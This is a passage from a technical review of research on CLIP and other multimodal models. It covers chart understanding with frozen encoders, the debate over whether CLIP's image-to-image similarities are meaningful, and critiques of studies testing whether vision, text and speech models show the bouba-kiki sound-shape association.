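Charts are another case where CLIP's scores are poor but its encoder is still useful. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding*, tested whether CLIP could pick the correct caption for a chart from a set that included deliberately similar wrong ones. They then trained LLaVA-1.5-13B on 250,000 chart examples, with CLIP's encoder frozen, and tested it on questions from the same datasets.

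| Dataset | Guessing a caption | CLIP choosing a caption | LLaVA before chart training | LLaVA after chart training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigureQA | 50% | 49% | 51% | 78% |
| DVQA, easy | 26% | 29% | 26% | 80% |
| DVQA, hard | 26% | 27% | 25% | 75% |
| PlotQA | 9% | 22% | 13% | 42% |

Choosing a caption and answering a question are different tasks, so the columns are not strictly comparable. But LLaVA improved greatly while the encoder stayed the same, and training the encoder too made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that poor retrieval doesn't necessarily mean lost information. When they gave the encoder random weights as a control, LLaVA's chart training failed to converge. This suggests that CLIP's pre-training mattered, although we can't tell from a failed training run how much information a random encoder preserves.

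Their results also show that the encoder still limits performance. When they fine-tuned CLIP on charts, using wrong captions that resembled the correct ones, and then froze it, LLaVA reached 86% on FigureQA. After training on 800,000 examples from DVQA alone, LLaVA reached 95% on the easy questions with the original encoder. With the fine-tuned encoder, it scored about 1 point higher on those questions and about 4 points higher on the hard ones. The original encoder may have lost some details, or stored them in a form that was harder to learn from.

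The results don't establish that LLaVA succeeds because it can extract information nonlinearly. Both this paper and the one by Li and colleagues suggest this explanation, on the grounds that cosine similarity is limited to linear comparisons. Li's team illustrates the point with the vectors $(10, 11, 12)$ and $(12, 11, 10)$, which have a cosine of 0.989 but opposite rank orders. But a linear rule separates them: subtracting the third number from the first gives -2 for the first vector and +2 for the second. LLaVA may have succeeded because it had the patch vectors, or because it learned during training which differences mattered.

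### Are CLIP's image-to-image similarities unreliable?

The search for CLIP-blind pairs also assumes that the cosine between two image embeddings is meaningful. In *Cross the Gap*, Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) argue that this cosine is a poor measure for CLIP because the training loss compares images only with texts. Two photos that each have a cosine of 0.8 with the word "cat" could have a cosine with each other anywhere from 0.28 to 1. They call the result "intra-modal misalignment".

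To avoid comparing images directly, the researchers turned the query image into a text embedding. They added an invented word to "a photo of" and adjusted the word's vector until the phrase's embedding came close to the image's. This text embedding worked better than the original image embedding for finding similar images. Converting texts into image embeddings made ordinary zero-shot classification worse, so conversion did not always help.

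Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that each image is compared with many texts, not just one. In a $d$-dimensional space, exact cosines with $d$ linearly independent texts determine the image's embedding. Let the rows of $T$ be those text embeddings, the rows of $X$ the image embeddings, and $S$ the table of cosines between them. Then

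$$S = TX^\top, \qquad X^\top = T^{-1}S$$

and $XX^\top$ gives every image-to-image cosine. The image similarities are therefore a consequence of the image-text similarities.

This answers the claim that image-to-image similarities are arbitrary, but they can still be poorly constrained. Suppose one text embedding is at $(1, 0)$ and another is at about $(0.995, 0.1)$. An image at $(x, y)$ has scores of $x$ and $0.995x + 0.1y$, so an error of 0.01 in the second score changes $y$ by 0.1. Directions in which texts hardly vary have little effect on CLIP's loss, but they count fully in the similarity between two images.

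Herzog and Wang also repeated one of Mistretta's tests, on photos of cats and dogs, with encoders never trained on language. They scored retrieval by mean average precision, which is high when the correct images rank near the top.

| Encoder | Retrieval with an image | Accuracy, 1 labelled image per class | Accuracy, 16 labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.1 | 84.2% | 99.7% |
| DINOv2 | 81.8 | 76.2% | 97.3% |
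| DINOv3 | 84.3 | 80.2% | 97.8% |

CLIP's retrieval score was 99.3 with a text query and lower with an image query. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which unlike CLIP are trained by comparing images with images, scored even lower with an image query, which weakens the case that CLIP's lower score is a sign of misalignment. Herzog and Wang attribute the lower scores to ambiguous queries, since a photo of a dog on a sofa doesn't show whether the search is for dogs or sofas.

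The comparison is less favourable to CLIP across 11 datasets. The researchers assigned each image to the class with the most similar average embedding, using 16 labelled images per class. CLIP scored 73.5%, DINOv2 78.2% and SigLIP 82.5%. Like CLIP, SigLIP is trained only by comparing images with texts, so this kind of training can produce good image similarities. But the models were trained on different data, so these scores can't isolate the effect of the loss.

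Herzog and Wang's alternative to Mistretta's method keeps only the directions in which the embeddings of ImageNet class names vary most. For a large CLIP model, it raised the average retrieval score from 53.7 to 61.3, compared with 57.0 for Mistretta's method. Their method also helped SigLIP 2, whose training includes comparisons between images, about as much as it helped SigLIP. But it made searches for driving scenes with the same weather or time of day slightly worse, presumably because class names contain little information about either. The best way to compare two images therefore depends on which differences matter for the task.

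Herzog and Wang acknowledge that their experiments don't rule out misalignment, and Magistri, Goswami and colleagues (2026) still defend that view in *IsoCLIP*. They analysed the matrices that project CLIP's image and text features into the shared space and found that a few dominant directions inflate cosines between images without separating matching pairs from non-matching ones. Removing the directions at both ends of the spectrum improved image retrieval. Both groups improve on the raw cosine by discarding some directions, but they disagree about why this works.

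Models other than CLIP also give high cosines to different images. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, on the same 10 million images with the same architecture. They found some image pairs that only CLIP embedded alike and others that only DINO did. Images of different letters and digits had an average cosine of 0.877 in DINO and 0.713 in CLIP. By the reasoning behind CLIP-blind pairs, this would mean that DINO, rather than CLIP, is blind to text.

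High similarity between image embeddings can be a useful clue to where an encoder is weak. When the researchers built LLaVA models on CLIP and DINO, the CLIP version scored 47.5% on questions about text in images and the DINO version 40.0%, while their scores on most other tasks were close. Still, even the DINO version could answer many questions about text.

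## Does a high similarity score show that a model links sounds with shapes?

When asked whether "kiki" is the name of a spiky shape or a round one, most people choose the spiky one. Unlike the answers in the tests so far, this one can't be checked against the picture. Researchers have used similarity scores to test whether multimodal models make the same association. The first study found strong evidence that they do, but most later studies, which used other stimuli and scoring rules, did not.

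### The bouba-kiki effect in people

The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described the effect in 1929, using a jagged and a rounded drawing and the invented words "takete" and "maluma". When later researchers used "kiki" and "bouba", 95% of people called the jagged figure "kiki". Verhoef, Shahrasbi and Kouwenhoven (2024), in *What does Kiki look like?*, review the proposed explanations, which include the acoustics of the sounds, the movements of the mouth and the shapes of the written letters.

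The 95% comes from an easy version of the task. People given two shapes and two words together tend to notice the contrast and pair them up. In a stricter study of 25 languages, people heard one word at a time and chose a shape for it. *Hearing Like Humans?* (Tsai, Chen et al., 2026) lists some of its results. English speakers made the expected choice 88% of the time for each word, and Japanese speakers 89% for "bouba" and 95% for "kiki". Mandarin speakers did so only 52% and 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

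### Scoring words along a direction

Alper and Averbuch-Elor wanted to test many invented words, or pseudowords, instead of one famous pair. Their test of CLIP had five steps:

1. Build "sharp" syllables from the consonants p, t, k, s, h and x and the vowels e, i and a, and "round" ones from b, d, g, m, n and l and the vowels o, u and a. A pseudoword is one syllable, then another, then the first again, as in "kitaki" or "bodubo". Each set has 18 syllables, which gives 18 × 18 = 324 pseudowords.
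2. Choose ten adjectives with sharp meanings, such as "spiky" and "jagged", and ten with round meanings, such as "plump" and "curved".
3. Put every word into a sentence, such as "a 3D rendering of a kitaki shaped object", and embed it with CLIP's text encoder.
4. Add up the embeddings of the sharp adjectives and subtract those of the round ones. The result is a direction that runs from round to sharp.
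5. Score each pseudoword by how far its embedding lies along that direction.

If $t_w$ is the embedding of word $w$, scaled to length one, then

$$d = \sum_{a\,\in\,\text{sharp}} t_a - \sum_{a\,\in\,\text{round}} t_a, \qquad \text{score}(w) = \frac{t_w \cdot d}{\|d\|}$$

They also tested Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. For each pseudoword, they generated 50 images, embedded them with CLIP's image encoder, and scored the average embedding along the same direction.

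The area under the ROC curve was 0.77 for CLIP and 0.74 for Stable Diffusion. This means a randomly chosen sharp pseudoword has a higher CLIP score than a randomly chosen round one 77% of the time. The researchers then did the reverse, building a direction from the 648 pseudowords and scoring the 20 adjectives along it. This gave areas of 0.98 for CLIP and 0.97 for Stable Diffusion.

Building the direction $d$ requires labelled words. The vectors $\bar a_s$ and $\bar a_r$ are the average embeddings of the sharp and round adjectives. A classifier that compares class averages labels a word $w$ sharp if $t_w \cdot \bar a_s > t_w \cdot \bar a_r$, which is the same as $t_w \cdot (\bar a_s - \bar a_r) > 0$, and $d$ is ten times that difference. "Zero-shot" here means that nothing was fitted to the items being tested. The classifier in the swapped test still uses 648 labelled pseudowords.

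The two tests are also less independent than they look. Let $\bar p_s$ and $\bar p_r$ be the average embeddings of the sharp and round pseudowords. In the original test, the average gap between the scores of the two groups is proportional to

$$(\bar p_s - \bar p_r)\cdot(\bar a_s - \bar a_r)$$

and swapping the roles gives the same product. The adjectives do better because their scores overlap less, so the 0.98 is mostly the same association measured on a different set of words. It also rests on only 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of adjectives.

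### Is the association visual?

The paper's supplement repeats the test with encoders trained only on text. All of them are language models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings.

| Model | Pseudowords | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| MPNet (text only) | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| DistilRoBERTa (text only) | 0.74 | 0.71 |
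| MiniLM (text only, smaller) | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| ALBERT (text only, smallest) | 0.50 | 0.54 |

On pseudowords, the two larger text-only models do as well as the models trained with images, so a score of 0.77 is no evidence that CLIP learned the association from pictures. CLIP could have learned it from English vocabulary, since words for round things may contain certain letters more often. A model can also associate a pseudoword with a real word it resembles, as "donudo" resembles "doughnut". CLIP clearly scores highest on the adjectives, but that test has only 20 words.

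Stable Diffusion provides better evidence of a visual effect than CLIP, because its scores come from pictures. The researchers ranked about 1,000 English adjectives along each model's pseudoword direction. Stable Diffusion's round end had "obese", "chubby" and "plump", and its sharp end had "triangular", "angular" and "jagged". CLIP's round end had "muggy", "soggy" and "gloomy", and its sharp end had "apelike", "flexible" and "diagonal". CLIP's direction seems to follow spelling at least as much as shape.

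People could only just see the difference in Stable Diffusion's pictures. Participants matched two generated images with two invented words, and were right 73% of the time for "kiki" and "bouba" and 55% of the time for other pseudowords, excluding those that resembled English words. The paper also gives overall success rates of 89% and 78% from a regression. These are hard to reconcile with the raw figures. They may describe a single reference question, since the regression included a separate effect for each question.

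Counting corners in the images gives a result similar to the raw figures. Images from sharp pseudowords averaged 12.75 corners, and those from round ones averaged 11.47. With 32,400 images, this difference is statistically very clear, but it is small compared with the variation between images. If the counts are roughly normally distributed, an image from a sharp pseudoword has more corners than one from a round pseudoword about 54% of the time.

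The famous pair, "kiki" and "bouba", turned out to be a poor test. Across nine prompts, CLIP's area under the curve for all the pseudowords stayed between 0.75 and 0.84. To compare the two words, the researchers ranked both among all the pseudowords and took the difference in percentile. This difference ranged from +67 points with "a picture of a ... object" to -35 with "a ... item", so a study with only these two words could have found either the expected effect or its reverse, depending on the prompt.

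### Japanese models

If models learn the association from vocabulary, a model trained on another language should learn that language's patterns. Iida and Funakura (2024), in *Investigating Iconicity in Vision-and-Language Models*, repeated the test with Japanese versions of CLIP and Stable Diffusion. CLIP scored 0.43 on pseudowords and 0.69 on adjectives, while Stable Diffusion scored 0.51 on pseudowords and 0.37 on adjectives.

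Some of the reversed letters match Japanese mimetic words. The models associated /p/ syllables more with round shapes, which fits the many Japanese words such as "pocha-pocha" (chubby) and "puku-puku" (puffing up). They associated /g/ syllables more with sharp shapes, as in "giza-giza" (serrated). Japanese speakers still match "bouba" and "kiki" to shapes in the usual way, so the models seem to have learned the associations in Japanese vocabulary, not the general human preference.

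This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and the comparison with English has other problems. The Japanese CLIP is much smaller than the English one, and the smaller text-only encoders showed no effect in English either. Iida and Funakura also wrote the pseudowords in Japanese characters, which mostly stand for whole syllables, so the model had no separate letter "p" to learn about.

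The direction itself is lopsided too. The researchers added up ten round adjectives and subtracted eight sharp ones:

$$10\,\bar a_r - 8\,\bar a_s = 9\,(\bar a_r - \bar a_s) + (\bar a_r + \bar a_s)$$

The extra term $\bar a_r + \bar a_s$ measures how close a pseudoword is to shape adjectives in general, regardless of whether they mean round or sharp. This term can be large because text embeddings in CLIP-style models all point in similar directions. Averaging each set before subtracting would have removed it. The adjective scores don't have this problem, but they are based on 80 pairs, and chance would typically move such a score about 0.14 away from 0.5, so neither 0.69 nor 0.37 is clearly different from guessing.

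### Tests with drawn shapes

Verhoef and colleagues argued that a test should resemble the experiments with people, which use drawings. They used 17 pairs of drawings, each with a jagged and a curved version. Nine pairs came from earlier human studies. For the other eight, they placed ten points at random in a circle and joined them with either straight lines or curves, so that nothing else distinguished the two kinds of drawing.

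For each drawing, they compared 36 syllables such as "loo" and "kee", each inserted into the sentence "The label for this image is ...". They tested CLIP, two other vision-language models (ViLT and BLIP2), and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

CLIP and GPT-4o showed the effect in an analysis of only the syllable that each model ranked highest. CLIP's odds of choosing a soft consonant such as "m" or "l" were about six times higher for curved drawings than for jagged ones. With only 34 drawings, this estimate is very rough, and its 95% interval runs from 1.05 to 47. An analysis of CLIP's probabilities for all 36 syllables showed no reliable effect. ViLT and BLIP2 did not show the expected pattern in either analysis.

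With two-syllable words, CLIP's top choices again tended to match the expected pairing of sounds and shapes. GPT-4o mostly gave the same answer regardless of the drawing. It produced "nohmoh" in 25 of 33 trials, 12 times for jagged drawings and 13 times for curved ones.

A later, larger study by the same group, *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef, 2025), tested two versions of CLIP, one with a convolutional image encoder (ResNet) and one with a vision transformer. They used the same number of drawings as before, ten prompts and several sets of invented words, including Alper and Averbuch-Elor's. For each drawing, they took the word with the highest probability, and a pair counted as correct only if both drawings got the right kind of word.

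To check the method, they also ran it with the 20 English adjectives. Both models matched about 80% of the pairs correctly, so the models could distinguish the drawings and connect them with words. With invented words, the results were mostly near chance. A few combinations of model, prompt and word set did better, but neither model did so consistently.

A second test used Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which parts of an image contribute most to a score. The researchers placed the two drawings of a pair side by side and checked which one contributed more to the similarity score for a given word. Neither model reliably beat chance on "bouba" and "kiki" or on "maluma" and "takete". The ResNet's failure is weak evidence against a link between sounds and shapes, because the round drawing contributed more even when the word was an adjective such as "spiky". The vision transformer passed the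 adjective check, so its failure on invented words is stronger evidence. However, its result changed in about a quarter of cases when the two drawings swapped places, and this noise would hide a weak effect.

### How the scoring rule changes the verdict

Suppose CLIP gives these invented cosines:

| | "bouba" | "kiki" |
|---|---|---|
| Round drawing | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Spiky drawing | 0.25 | 0.24 |

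If the model has to choose a word for each drawing, it chooses "bouba" both times, and the pair counts as a failure. If it has to choose a drawing for each word, it gets both right. The scores contain the expected association, but the first rule misses it because "bouba" has a higher score overall. The second rule would fail with a model that favours round drawings, because the model would choose them for every word.

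One can cancel both biases, as the lenient score on MMVP did, by adding the two expected pairings and subtracting the other two:

$$D = s(\text{round, bouba}) + s(\text{spiky, kiki}) - s(\text{round, kiki}) - s(\text{spiky, bouba})$$

In the example, $D = 0.26 + 0.24 - 0.23 - 0.25 = 0.02$. Raising every score for "bouba" by the same amount leaves $D$ unchanged, and so does raising every score for the round drawing.

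This matters for the 2025 study because each model mostly chose from a few words, whatever the drawing. As with LLaVA on MMVP, a pair score near the 25% expected from guessing therefore doesn't rule out a weak association. To rule one out, researchers would have to compare the number of pairs with both answers right to the number with both wrong.

Verhoef's analysis of all the probabilities comes closer to measuring $D$, and it found no reliable association for CLIP. A strong association is therefore unlikely, but with only 17 pairs of drawings, the analysis could easily have missed a weak one.

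| Test of CLIP | What it compares | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alper and Averbuch-Elor | Pseudowords with adjectives, both as text | Ranking of all the scores | 0.77 area under the curve |
| Verhoef and colleagues, top choice | Syllables with drawings | Best syllable for each drawing | Expected association, estimated very roughly |
| Verhoef and colleagues, all syllables | Syllables with drawings | Probabilities of all syllables | No reliable effect |
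| Kouwenhoven and colleagues, invented words | Words with drawings | Best word right for both drawings of a pair | Near chance |
| Kouwenhoven and colleagues, adjectives | Words with drawings | Best word right for both drawings of a pair | About 80% |

The stimuli differ too. Stable Diffusion's images are renderings of objects, so they resemble CLIP's training images more than abstract line drawings do. They also vary in colour, texture and subject, any of which could affect the score. The line drawings remove those differences. They may be unfamiliar to CLIP, but the adjective results suggest that it handles them fairly well.

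Model size is another possible explanation for the opposite conclusions. Alper and Averbuch-Elor used a large OpenCLIP model whose text encoder alone has 340 million parameters, while the whole CLIP model that Verhoef's team used has 151 million. None of these studies ran both the text test and the drawing test on the same CLIP model, so the disagreement could partly reflect differences between the models.

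The results are compatible because they concern different claims. The text test supports the claim that CLIP's text encoder places certain letter patterns closer to words with sharp or round meanings. Kouwenhoven and colleagues accept this claim, and note that models trained only on text can pick up such regularities. The drawing tests concern the stronger claim that a model links an unfamiliar word's form to a shape it sees. The evidence for this in CLIP is weak and inconsistent. The generated images support a version of the stronger claim for Stable Diffusion, because the wording of a prompt slightly changes the shapes in the picture, but this effect could still come from the meanings of similar English words.

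### Models that hear speech

All of these tests use written words, so they can't show that a model links *sounds* with anything. CLIP never receives sound. As *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear* (2024) points out, a model could still learn something about sounds indirectly, from spelling patterns and written discussions of how words sound.

In *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (2025), Jeong, Lee and colleagues compared written and spoken input in generative models that accept both. They built 2,930 pseudowords and labelled them on scales such as sharp versus round, using existing human ratings of speech sounds. They then asked each model which of a scale's two adjectives fitted a word better. The table shows macro-F1, which averages the accuracy measure F1 over the two answers. Random guessing gives about 50.

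| Model | Ordinary spelling | Phonetic symbols | Synthesised speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 53.8 | 72.7 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 53.7 | 73.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7 | 76.9 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.2 | 71.9 | 52.1 |

Every model did best with phonetic symbols and much worse when given audio of the word. If the association depended on audio, we would expect the reverse. The symbols also represent the speech sounds that the researchers used to calculate the labels, so a model trained on text about sound symbolism could infer the answer. Ten people who listened to recordings scored 58 on this scale for real and invented words combined, so the task appears to be hard for people too, at least when the speech is synthetic and they choose between adjectives instead of shapes.

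Tsai and colleagues gave eight models recordings of people speaking 536 pseudowords and had the models rate how rounded and how pointed each one sounded. The best model, Qwen3-Omni, had a correlation of 0.47 with human listeners' ratings. The highest correlation possible, given how consistent the human ratings were, was 0.84. Three models showed no significant correlation.

Even 0.47 doesn't establish that a model judges the sound, because it could recognise the letters and rate those. The researchers therefore checked which acoustic features predicted the ratings. The strongest predictor of people's ratings was spectral tilt, which describes how a sound's energy is divided between low and high frequencies. Words with similar tilt got similar ratings, with a correlation of 0.43. For the models, that correlation was never above 0.06.

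Four of the models also accept images, so Tsai's team could run the classic experiment with recordings of "bouba" and "kiki" and two shapes.

| | "Bouba" matched to round | "Kiki" matched to pointed | Correlation with people's ratings of shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 62% | 0.99 (upper limit) |
| Gemma4-E4B | 51% | 50% | 0.95 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 67% | 64% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 18% | 77% | 0.94 |
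| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0.97 |

Gemma always chose the shape that came first in the prompt. MiniCPM did so 70% of the time, and Qwen chose the pointed shape in about 80% of trials, regardless of the word. The right-hand column shows that difficulty seeing the shapes didn't cause these results.

Gemini got a perfect score, but it probably recognised the two words, which are among the most famous in psychology. A test with one famous pair can't distinguish a model that links sounds with shapes from one whose training data described the link. Gemini's ratings of the 536 pseudowords had a correlation of only 0.39 with people's.

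### An experiment that could decide

For CLIP, the first step would be to run the text test and the drawing test on the same models, in several sizes. The drawings are easy to generate, so researchers could average $D$ over hundreds of pairs instead of 17, using many unfamiliar pseudowords and a set of prompts fixed in advance. They could also run the tests with adjectives to check that the method works.

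Showing that CLIP links sounds with shapes would also require a better baseline. Alper and Averbuch-Elor compare their scores with 0.50, the result of random scoring. But their 648 pseudowords use only 12 consonants and five vowels, so if CLIP happens to place words with "k" far from words with "m" for any reason, hundreds of scores shift together. There are 924 ways to label six of the 12 consonants "sharp". Repeating the test with many of these splits, much like a control task, would show how often an arbitrary split scores as high as 0.77.

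A further step could separate the two claims. Let $v$ be the embedding of a round drawing minus that of its spiky partner, and $t$ the embedding of a round pseudoword minus that of a sharp one. Then $D = v \cdot t$. Let $u$ be the adjective direction, scaled to length one and pointing from sharp to round. Splitting $t$ into a part along $u$ and a remainder $t'$ gives

$$D = (v \cdot u)(t \cdot u) + v \cdot t'$$

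The left-hand term measures the route through word meanings, in which the pseudoword resembles "round" and "round" matches the drawing. In a model that passes both the text test and the adjective check, this term should be positive on average, so a small positive $D$ would not be surprising. The right-hand term is what remains after removing the adjectives' direction. If it were reliably positive across new words and drawings, CLIP would have a link between word forms and shapes that doesn't depend on those adjectives. Repeating the test with the directions of other shape words removed, such as "ball" and "thorn", would then be worthwhile.

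Researchers could test whether images contribute anything by training two text encoders of the same size on the same captions, one with the pictures and one without, and comparing their scores on the text test. If the encoder trained with pictures scores higher, the difference might still come from lettering in the photographs, since a written "o" is round and a written "k" is not.

Most of the material needed to test models that accept speech already exists. Tsai and colleagues had 536 rated recordings and 90 rated shapes, but their matching task used only two of each. Pairing every recording with every shape would prevent a model from succeeding by recognising a famous pair. Researchers could then alter a recording's spectral tilt while keeping the word recognisable, and give the model a written transcript as a comparison. If the model's choice of shape changed with the tilt, it would be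 responding to the sound and not just to the spelling.
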